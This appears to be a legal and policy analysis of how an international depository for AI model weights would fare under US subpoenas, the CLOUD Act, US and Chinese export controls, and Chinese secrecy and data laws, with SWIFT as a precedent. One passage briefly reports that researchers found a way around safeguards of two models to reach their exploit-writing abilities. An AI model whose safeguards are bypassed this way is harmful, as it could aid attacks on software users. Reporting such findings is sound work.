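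After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT in the United States to trace terrorist money. It demanded messages in bulk, including European ones, instead of asking about named suspects. The data went into a "black box", which the Treasury could search for terrorism investigations, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). SWIFT told its overseers but not its customers. One of the overseers, Belgium's central bank, said the matter was outside its powers.

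By the time The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, the Treasury had issued 64 subpoenas, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Beslissing van 9 december 2008* (2008). In its opinion of September 2006, the commission found that SWIFT had failed to meet its obligations under Belgian privacy law. It recognised that American and European law conflicted, but criticised SWIFT for "substantial errors of judgement" and said the company should have alerted European authorities from the start. SWIFT (2006) replied that it had obeyed lawful and mandatory subpoenas served on its US branch.

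Two years later, after a longer investigation, the commission reversed its position and concluded that SWIFT had fully complied with Belgian data protection law, as the law firm Hunton reported. According to SWIFT's own announcement, Swift (2008), the commission also accepted that SWIFT had a duty to obey lawful subpoenas in the United States. This second decision is more worrying for a depository than the first, because it suggests that a custodian's own regulator may eventually excuse it for obeying a foreign government.

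### Moving the data to Switzerland

In October 2007 SWIFT announced plans for a new operations centre in Switzerland, which would let it process European messages within Europe, according to a timeline on the blog Surveillant Identity (2014). When the new system began around the start of 2010, messages between European banks stayed on servers in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Treasury could no longer get them from the American centre and sought an agreement with the EU.

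The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010, and a revised one took effect that August. Under it, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks whether the request justifies the need for the data and is as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves the request, it legally binds SWIFT in both the EU and the United States.

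The move to Switzerland therefore gave Europe a say in the conditions for the transfers but did not stop them. Europol's check was also weak at first. In 2011 the body supervising Europol's handling of personal data reported that the written requests were too abstract to verify properly. If a depository gives an outside body the power to approve releases, the treaty should list the facts each request must contain and require the body to refuse any request that omits one.

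### Iran's banks

SWIFT's European base also required it to follow EU sanctions. In March 2012 the EU prohibited financial messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. The US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT at the time, but the order that bound the company came from the EU. Many of the banks returned in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect.

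In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again. This time only the United States had restored its sanctions, and an EU regulation barred European companies from complying with many of them. SWIFT said it acted to protect the stability and integrity of the global financial system, but American pressure very likely played a part.

A private depository could face the same choice if the United States threatened its bank accounts unless it turned away Chinese inspectors. The host state's law might require it to admit them, but its managers could decide that losing access to dollars was worse than a fine at home. A treaty promise from the United States not to penalise the depository, its banks or its suppliers would address that threat more directly than a favourable Swiss or Belgian law.

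### Orders that follow the custodian

SWIFT's American branch held the data the Treasury wanted, but a government can often obtain data stored elsewhere too, because court orders are addressed to people and companies. If a company has an office, employees or enough business in a country, the courts there can generally order it to produce data it controls abroad, and fine it if it refuses.

In the early 1980s, a US court fined Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodity trader, $50,000 a day for withholding documents from a tax investigation. Swiss authorities then seized the papers to stop them from leaving Switzerland, but the fines continued. Swiss criminal law on foreign orders can thus keep material in the country without protecting its custodian from foreign fines.

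The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled how this principle applies to online data. Microsoft had fought a US warrant for emails on a server in Dublin, and an appeals court had ruled in its favour in 2016. Under the Act, a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services must preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This duty doesn't depend on an agreement with the host state, so Luxembourg's promise to the Red Cross about such agreements doesn't affect it.

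The Act has several limits:

- It applies to communication services and to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. A US court must also have jurisdiction over the company.
- Investigators need the same legal process as for data stored at home. For the contents of files, they would normally seek a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime.
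- A provider can ask the court to cancel or change an order that would make it break foreign law. The Act's own procedure for this covers only customers who are neither Americans nor US residents, and only the law of states that have a CLOUD Act agreement, such as the United Kingdom. In other cases the provider has to rely on older and less predictable rules about respect for foreign law.
- The Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it can't read.

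### Rented servers and American contractors

Suppose a depository rents server space in Zurich from an American cloud company and uploads a Chinese developer's weights. The company offers storage to the public and controls the servers, so a US warrant could require it to hand over the files. A prosecutor might get one by showing probable cause to believe that the Chinese model contained stolen American trade secrets. The court could also order the company to keep the warrant secret.

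If the depository kept the drives in its own vault and served only the two governments, it would probably not be offering storage "to the public", so the CLOUD Act's disclosure rule would be unlikely to cover it. If it had an office in New York, it could still face ordinary subpoenas unless the United States had accepted its immunity.

The risk from an American contractor depends on what it can access. A company that manages the servers remotely may be able to copy the files, and a US court could treat that ability as control, whereas a company that repairs the cooling system has no control over them. A US court can also subpoena an American citizen living abroad to testify or produce documents. That would include an American engineer in Geneva who held a key share, even if Switzerland had granted the kind of immunity that Luxembourg gives the Red Cross's contractors.

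Keeping the models on offline drives that outside technicians can't read would avoid most of these orders, including orders for Chinese suppliers to hand over the American deposit. It would not protect either deposit from espionage. The CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations, and an intelligence agency that wanted the Chinese model might prefer to buy the company that makes the depository's locks.

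### Who holds the keys

Encryption, the usual answer to these orders, makes them harmless only where the cloud company can hand over nothing but an unreadable file.

| Who can decrypt | What an order to the cloud company yields | Who else could be compelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud company | The readable model | Nobody else is needed |
| The depository, with its own equipment | An encrypted file | The depository and its staff |
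| The depositor alone | An encrypted file | The depositor, by its home state |
| Any three of five key holders | An encrypted file | Any three holders |

Cloud companies commonly encrypt stored files and manage the keys for their customers, so a contract that promises encryption may describe the arrangement in the first row. Under the arrangement in the third row, the depositor has the most secrecy but can also veto every release.

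Splitting the key works better, as long as the parties count the holders by which governments can compel them. Even with five holders in five countries, the United States may be able to collect three shares if one holder works for an American company, another is a US citizen, and a third keeps the share in an American cloud account. The treaty should allow no government to reach more than two of the five holders, and should apply the same limit to close allies taken together. This would also stop any such group from blocking a release.

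A government might also try to compel the manufacturer of the key-storage devices. In 2016 the United States asked a court to make Apple write software that would help investigators unlock an iPhone. It withdrew the request after finding another way in, so the case never settled how much help a manufacturer must give. A depository should not install any software update, even one labelled urgent, until both treaty parties have examined it.

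Encryption does not protect against an order to delete a file or close an account. A cloud company that received such an order could prevent an inspection without learning anything about the model, much as SWIFT could cut off a bank without reading its messages. Keeping copies in the depository's own vaults in two countries would be a better defence. The weights are also decrypted while inspectors test the model, so the depository should own the testing computers too. If it rented them from a cloud company and a US order arrived during a test, the company might be able to copy the weights.

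## US export controls on model weights and keys

A depository is useful only if developers can lawfully send models to it. As of December 2026, no US export rule applies specifically to model weights, so the US developer in the example could probably send an unclassified model to Switzerland without a licence. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two named models overnight, and it could do the same to a model already in escrow.

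### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, unrelated to the Basel bank with the same initials), are the main US export rules for civilian goods, software and technology. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States, including items in transit between two other countries, and US-origin items wherever they are. The American weights would therefore stay subject to the regulations in a Swiss vault, and moving them to a reserve vault in Lisbon would normally be a "reexport". The Chinese developer's drives would be subject to the regulations while passing through an American airport, so the developer should avoid routing them through one.

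Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A Chinese inspector reading the American weights in California would therefore raise much the same export-control question as one reading them in Geneva.

Many items subject to the regulations need no licence. The Bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and it restricts exports to certain users and for certain uses. Anything subject to the regulations but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and exporters can usually send it to most countries without a licence. The Bureau can also place an item in a temporary category while it decides how to classify it, or tell one company, in an is-informed letter, that named exports need a licence. Published weights fall outside the regulations, but they don't need escrow.

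### The weights control of January 2025

The list had an entry for weights for a time, ECCN 4E091, which the Bureau created in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. The one-trillion-parameter model in the example would have reached the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26.

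Exporting such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the Bureau would presume denial for every destination except a short list of partners. The list had 18 foreign destinations, including Belgium and the Netherlands but not Switzerland, Austria or Luxembourg. Under that rule, a depository in any of those three countries would have had to overcome the presumption of denial.

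A companion rule extended the control to some models made abroad with advanced chips that were subject to US controls. It might have covered the Chinese deposit too, if the developer had trained the model on such chips.

Neither rule ever had practical effect. Most of the compliance duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule formally removed the entry for weights, effective 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the companion rule was also removed.

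Model weights remained subject to the regulations after their separate entry was removed, and the Bureau could write a new entry while a model was in escrow. Depositors also have reason to consider how the Bureau treated neutral host states when it last drew up a list of trusted destinations.

### The Anthropic letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

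Public reports linked the order to a warning from another US company. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to their ability to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this background and the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

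- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the Bureau require a licence for any item subject to them if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Lawyers and legislators questioned both. Mayer Brown called it novel to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology covers information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify one. The firm also objected to treating remote use as an export, because three advisory opinions the Bureau issued between 2009 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security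 Act to give the Bureau power over remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had it.

The letter's worldwide scope was another weakness, because the military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Swiss. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

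Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained restricted. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to change the requirements again. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing the Bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented.

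No court ruled on any of this. Legion, a US company that builds software for litigators and employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion later dropped its claims voluntarily (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

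The objections about remote use would not help a depositor, because shipping a drive of readable weights to Zurich is an export in the ordinary sense, whether or not a chatbot subscription is one. The objections about worldwide scope and procedure would still apply, but a lawsuit to save an inspection could take longer than the inspection itself. If a similar letter arrived during an escrow, the developer would have to immediately stop sending weights or keys to the depository and apply for a licence.

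The letter of 26 June is a more encouraging precedent. It exempted named organisations and covered their foreign employees, and an international depository would need that kind of exemption for its staff. A depository should ask for one before accepting a deposit but, given Lutnick's reservation, should not rely on it too heavily.

### Sending an encrypted file

The developer may be able to avoid making an export at all. In 2016 the Bureau revised the regulations to clarify how they apply to technology and software sent or stored electronically (Federal Register, 2016). Under section 734.18(a)(5), sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if it meets four conditions.

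First, the material must be unclassified. Commercial models normally are, but the US government could classify a model with military uses, and classified material is subject to separate rules.

Second, the developer must secure the file with end-to-end encryption. The file must never be readable between the originator and the intended recipient, and nobody may give the means of decryption to a third party. This condition is harder for an escrow to meet than the other three.

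Third, the encryption must use cryptographic modules that meet the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management that follows current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Equally or more effective methods also qualify. Because the provision covers storing as well as sending, a deposit lasting decades would probably have to keep up with the guidance. The depository could do this by adding a new layer of encryption around the old one, without decrypting the file.

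Fourth, nobody may intentionally store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. These countries, listed in the regulations as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The depository could keep the American model in Switzerland, Austria or Luxembourg, but it could not put a second copy in China as a gesture of balance. Passing through such a country over the internet does not count as storage there.

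The provision covers "technology" and "software", and it isn't settled which category model weights fall into. The January 2025 entry classified them as technology. If weights were neither, they might not be subject to the regulations at all, since information outside the definition of technology generally isn't.

An encrypted deposit might even escape an is-informed letter. Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau require a licence for exports, reexports and transfers, and sending a file that meets the four conditions is none of these. This is an inference from the text, and a department that treated remote use of a model as an export might well reject it. A developer would therefore be unwise to ship the drives on that argument alone.

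### Handing over the key

Section 734.19 covers "access information", the regulations' term for keys, passwords and other codes that open protected technology or software. If sending someone the readable weights would need an authorisation, sending that person the key needs a comparable one when the sender knows the key will lead to an unauthorised release. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that such a release is highly probable, so a sender can't avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

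The rule adds no licence requirement. If the developer could send readable weights to Switzerland without a licence, it could send the key there too. A shipment that fails one of the four conditions becomes an ordinary export, which often needs no licence for an EAR99 item, so the failure alone does not break the law. The rule's details matter when the Bureau has restricted the model, as it did in June 2026.

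Suppose it has, and the US developer keeps the only key. The regulations let the originator and the recipient be the same person, so the developer can treat the deposit as a file it is storing for itself. Because it has given nobody else the means of decryption, the deposit is probably not an export. But the developer will need an authorisation when a release is due, and the US government can prevent the release by refusing it. The encryption provision therefore doesn't settle whether a Chinese inspector may ever see the model.

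If the depository holds the whole key, the outcome depends on who the "intended recipient" is. If the depository only stores the file for the developer, it is a third party with the means of decryption, so the deposit fails the second condition. The deposit also fails if the intended recipients are the inspectors who will later test the model. If the depository is itself the intended recipient, giving it the key seems to satisfy the wording of the definition.

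The State Department's parallel rule for weapons technology, as published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), limits the intended recipient to the originator, a US person in the United States, and certain others. The civilian rule has no such limit, which offers some support for treating a foreign depository as the recipient. Section 734.19 would still apply to the key. A developer that sent the key to a depository three days before a scheduled inspection would find it hard to deny knowing that a release would follow. The denial would be more plausible if the developer had sent the key years earlier, for a release that might never happen.

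The regulations do not mention split keys, so it is unclear whether splitting the key avoids the export controls. It might, because no single holder in the five-holder example could open the file, but the developer would still have given third parties everything they need to open it together.

Careful drafting of the share scheme cannot remove the difficulty. Suppose k shares are needed to open the file and the developer gives m shares to other people. If m is at least k, those people can open the file without the developer, so the developer has arguably provided the means of decryption. If m is less than k, they can't open the file, but they also can't complete a release without the developer's cooperation. The shares therefore satisfy the encryption provision most clearly when the developer can veto a release.

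Because three of the five shares are required, the developer would have to keep three to be legally safe. The proposed limit of two holders per government would solve the political problem but weaken the legal argument, because others would hold at least three shares. These answers, like those in the table, are inferences from the regulations and assume that the Bureau has restricted the model.

| Who holds the key | Is sending the encrypted file an export? | When does handing over access need authorisation? | Can the developer alone block a release? |
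| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Probably not | At release | Yes |
| The depository | Yes, unless the depository counts as the recipient | At deposit, if the developer then knows a release will follow | No |
| Split, with enough shares outside the developer to open the file | Uncertain | Perhaps when the developer sends the share that completes the set | No |
| Split, with the developer keeping enough shares to block | Probably not | When the developer contributes its shares | Yes |

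I would not design an escrow that relies on the more generous readings. The developer should seek a licence that covers the encrypted file, the key or its shares, movement between vaults, and release to named inspectors. The developer could still use the encryption provision as a second defence if the Bureau suspended the licence after the drives had left.

Release to China would need the most explicit approval. Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items. If the Chinese inspectors worked for a military-intelligence service, or would share what they learned with one, the release could need a licence even if the Bureau had never written to the developer.

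### Testing on American chips

Testing a model, unlike storing it, requires advanced AI chips. The rule of November 2026 restricts the use of American chips in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. BIS now calls AI "super intelligence", so the rule's references to "SI" models and chips cover ordinary AI.

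The new section 744.24 concerns data centres that provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) "to or for" companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Exporters need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into such a data centre. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

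The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That implies 16,000 TPP per chip, close to the 15,840 TPP (990 × 16) calculated from the H100's speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

Testing one model would take far fewer chips. The Chinese weights in the example occupy 2 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold them. A test also needs working memory, so it might take 40 chips, or 640,000 TPP, which is about 5% of the threshold. The depository would have to run nearly 19 such tests at once for Chinese companies to exceed the threshold.

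Renting could bring a test much closer to the threshold, because the limit applies to all the computing that a data centre provides to or for Chinese-headquartered companies. It also combines linked sites that share workloads. If a landlord already provided 11.5 million TPP to Chinese customers, a 40-chip test for the Chinese developer would raise the total to 12.14 million. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can become subject to the licence requirement when their use changes. The landlord might therefore refuse the test.

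A dedicated cluster would not be shared with the landlord's other customers, but it could fall under an older rule that has no 12 million threshold. Since 2023, that rule has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau interprets that phrase to cover a Chinese company that buys the chips directly or indirectly, or that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Holland & Knight warn that the Bureau expects companies that read the older rule more narrowly to report their own violations.

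On that interpretation, a 50-chip cluster could be a problem if the Chinese developer paid for it or used it 60% of the time, even though its 800,000 TPP would be a fifteenth of the new threshold. The depository should buy the chips with its own money and have its own staff run the tests, so that it is the user. It could then argue that it was testing the model for the treaty rather than for the developer. That argument is uncertain, because the Bureau reads "for" broadly enough to cover a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

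Confidentiality could also keep a depository from buying chips. An exporter must get enough information about how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the Bureau presumes that the exporter has the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. A depository that treated records of its depositors' identities as inviolable archives could lose its supplier. Its founding treaty should let it disclose who the depositors are and how much computing each test uses, while keeping the models and results secret.

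The rule's legal basis is disputed. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes earlier advice from the Bureau that a service providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. The firm also notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) questions the claim that the 2023 rule always covered remote computing for Chinese companies. A chip supplier is unlikely to test these arguments for one small customer, so the depository should get a licence for its testing computers before buying them.

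### The exception for international inspectors

The United States already lets some international inspectorates receive controlled items without individual licences. Section 740.11 of the regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The section is a precedent for giving a treaty body general permission, but neither the IAEA provisions nor the OPCW provisions would suit a model depository without major changes.

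The IAEA's exception applies to goods and software for official inspections. Exporters can send them to its headquarters in Vienna or its field offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The agency can then send them on to any country if it keeps control of or safeguards them, and returns them when they are no longer needed. A depository could use the same terms to move drives between its vaults.

But that exception does not cover technology, and the Bureau's former entry for weights classified them as technology. The exception also excludes items on the Bureau's Very Sensitive List and many encryption products. A depository's key-storage devices might need a different permission even if its models qualified.

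The OPCW's exception is broader in one respect, because it covers technology that inspectors learn about at a site, including what foreign members of the team see and hear in the United States. That could be a template for letting a mixed team examine weights. The organisation must keep "effective control" of the items it receives, and the exception depends on strict protection of business secrets. However, the exception excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States. A deposited model is more like such a sample than like an inspector's instruments, because the exporting country wants to protect the material itself.

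Section 740.11 also covers exports that support a US government agreement with an international organisation. A depository could perhaps use this provision without waiting for a new exception. The agreement must be authorised by law, in force, and subject to the president's control by other means. The head of the responsible department, or a delegate, must authorise the export in writing and list the items and their recipients. The exporter must also have a contract with a department to provide the items. The US government could therefore hire the developer to supply the deposit under the treaty.

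The government could also export the weights itself for such a programme, but not merely as a forwarding agent for a private company. The exception for "cooperating governments" covers a civil international body only if all its members are cooperating governments. The regulations give the United Nations and the World Bank as examples of bodies that don't qualify, and China's membership would disqualify a depository too.

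A special exception would be clearer. To work for escrow, it should:

- cover weights, encrypted files, keys and key shares, whether the Bureau classifies them as technology or software;
- name the depository's vaults and allow movement between them;
- permit release to inspectors from every treaty party, including China, under conditions the treaty sets;
- continue to apply to material already deposited if the Bureau closes the exception to new deposits.

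The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* bars a company from using any exception once its authorisation to do so has been suspended or revoked. If the United States created an exception by regulation alone, the Chinese government would therefore have to rely on it not to suspend or revoke that authorisation, unless it also promised the licence by treaty.

### Why host-state immunity doesn't protect the exporter

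The depository's immunity does not exempt a developer from its home state's export controls. A US developer that sends weights without a required licence commits the offence in the United States, and prosecutors can bring a case there without entering the vault or suing the depository.

The IAEA has immunity and is exempt from Austrian export restrictions, but American exporters still need a US licence or exception to send it controlled equipment. Section 740.11 mentions the agency by name for this reason, which would be unnecessary if a headquarters agreement excused exporters from US controls.

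If the United States accepted the depository's immunity, US courts could not order the drives returned, but the Bureau could still refuse licences for replacement equipment or forbid the developer to send key shares. The depository's immunity would also not protect the developer in a US court if the developer had shipped the weights knowing that the depository planned to release them to China without a licence.

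The United States would have to give up these powers itself. In the founding treaty, it could agree to license the deposit, the keys and any release the treaty requires, and not to penalise a developer for complying. It should also write this promise into its regulations before the first deposit, because an export officer or a court might not treat the treaty alone as a licence. China would have to make matching changes to its law before the Chinese developer could safely send anything.

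## Chinese and US secrecy laws that restrict deposit abroad

A Chinese developer that wanted to send a drive containing its model to Geneva might need permission from several authorities, because China has separate laws for state secrets, data that affects national security, and technology exports. A US developer faces fewer restrictions, mainly export controls, as long as its model is unclassified. If the US government classified the model, an export licence would no longer be enough.

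### China's State Secrets Law

Article 2 of China's Law on Guarding State Secrets defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authority has designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time (Chinese text in NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision in force since 1 May 2024 kept the original definition.

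A powerful commercial model becomes a state secret in China only if a body with classification authority designates it as one, which is much more likely if the developer works for the army or a ministry. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* (2024), the revised state secrets law mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets.

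Training data poses a less obvious risk. The revised law requires agencies to guard against leaks from combining separate pieces of data, and to protect the combination if it amounts to a state secret. Training combines vast amounts of data, so an official could argue that the weights contain a state secret even if no single training document did.

Chinese law bans mailing or shipping a "carrier" of state secrets, such as a classified drive, out of the country. Carrying or transmitting one abroad requires approval from the competent department. A courier with approval could take a classified drive to Geneva, but a freight company could not ship it there.

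These rules depend on whether the material leaves China, so a treaty organisation has no advantage over a foreign company. The Criminal Law also punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets to institutions, organisations or people abroad. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, and especially serious cases carry ten years to life. Courts can impose the death penalty if the harm to the state and the people is particularly grave.

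China's 2024 secrecy law makes it harder to tell who can approve a transfer to a foreign body. The 2010 law named the relevant departments of the State Council (China's central government) and the provinces, and required a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 law refers only to "relevant state rules". A depository's founding treaty should therefore name the Chinese authority that will approve deposits, and China should confirm that this authority's approval is sufficient.

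The revision also widened investigators' powers. They can seize files and devices, question staff and carry out technical surveillance, according to Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*. If they suspected an outgoing drive contained secrets, they could hold it while they checked. The developer should get a written ruling on the model's status before arranging to send the drive abroad.

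### Foreign agencies and important data

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers any record of information in electronic or other form, which includes model weights. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authority. Earlier drafts applied only when the foreign body had requested the data. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, explains that the final text dropped this condition, so a company that volunteers data also needs approval.

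A depository that only stores files is probably not a judicial or law enforcement body, and an organisation that China helped to found is not obviously "foreign" in the sense of belonging to another state. However, the inspectors who later examine the Chinese deposit might work for a US enforcement agency, and a regulator could treat the deposit and its release as a single transfer to that agency. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) also discusses the article in connection with foreign parties who collect evidence for civil disputes, so a narrow reading isn't safe.

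Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the relevant laws and the treaties China has joined, according to the translation in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The founding treaty could therefore name the inspectors' agencies and give China's approval for releases in advance.

The law's rules on "important data" apply no matter who receives the data. China's cyberspace regulator defines such data broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The law gives stricter protection to "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods and major public interests.

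Under Chinese law, a company must pass a security assessment by the regulator before sending important data abroad. Since March 2024, companies have had to submit data for assessment as important data only if an authority has told them it is important or has said so publicly. For model weights, the assessment might depend on whether someone could extract the training data from them. Since January 2025, companies have also generally had to assess the risks themselves before giving important data to anyone else, which would include a depository.

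An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI in January 2026. The article requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen security supervision but creates no detailed duties, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. China's legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published a draft. Negotiators seeking a Chinese exemption for escrow could ask for it in any resulting AI law.

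### China's export controls on models

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including related technical data. The commerce ministry licenses exports and examines who will use the item and for what. It can also impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items, much as the US Commerce Department can do with an is-informed letter. On 5 August 2026, the Chinese ministry used this law to tighten controls on drone-related items going to the United States, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's 深圳市商务发展促进中心. The ministry could treat a Chinese model with clear military uses the same way.

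China's separate catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export is a more immediate obstacle. It is based on the Foreign Trade Law rather than the Export Control Law. The July 2025 revision added battery-making technologies, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, with exports of 6 to be banned and 17 restricted. The proposal came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

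The proposal was still a draft on 17 November, when the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal analysed it in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The entries most relevant to the example deposit are these:

| Trigger in the draft | Treatment | The one-trillion-parameter Chinese model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on China's core data, then used to provide services | Banned | Depends on the training data |
| Trained on China's important data, then used to provide services | Licence, with exclusions | Depends on the training data |
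| Core technology of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Licence | Probably below |
| Core technology of a model with at least 2 trillion parameters | Licence | Below |
| Core technology of a model at a leading global level | Licence | Possible |

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a one-trillion-parameter model would reach 2 × 10^25 operations at about 3.3 trillion tokens. Many Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each token, which reduces the number of operations.

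The ranking test is much broader, covering models in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body. A treaty would probably concern leading models, so the Chinese deposit could easily meet this test.

The training-data tests apply to models of any size, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account. A model trained on important data is excluded from that entry if the data was lawfully available to the public. It is also excluded if the developer takes the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used, did not substantially improve research in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's output. For a model trained on 3.3 trillion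 tokens, the limit would be 3.3 billion. Neither exclusion applies to the other entries.

### Would escrow count as a technology export?

Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad meets that test, but letting foreigners use it through an online interface does not. Storing the model on a drive in a Geneva vault is closer to installing it abroad, even if nobody runs it there.

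Inspectors in Geneva could therefore query a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a Chinese technology-export licence. The US government, by contrast, treated remote use as an export in June 2026. Online access would be enough for many safety tests, but inspectors couldn't examine the weights and would need another way to confirm which model they were querying.

One part of the October announcement is already in force. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the proposed technologies, even if the export has already begun. Registration is required in four cases:

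- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad, for example by authorising someone to use the weights.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
- The ministry tells the company to register.

Plain storage doesn't clearly fit the first three cases, but an agreement that lets inspectors run the model looks like a licence for use abroad. Giving the depository legal title to the weights would create another trigger, so the developer should keep it. The developer should probably register anyway. Yuyuan Tantian reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

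A company cannot reliably avoid these controls by restructuring. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed because of a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk interprets the registration rule on foreign control as a response to that case. A depository that accepted weights from a relocated Chinese company could later face a demand to return them.

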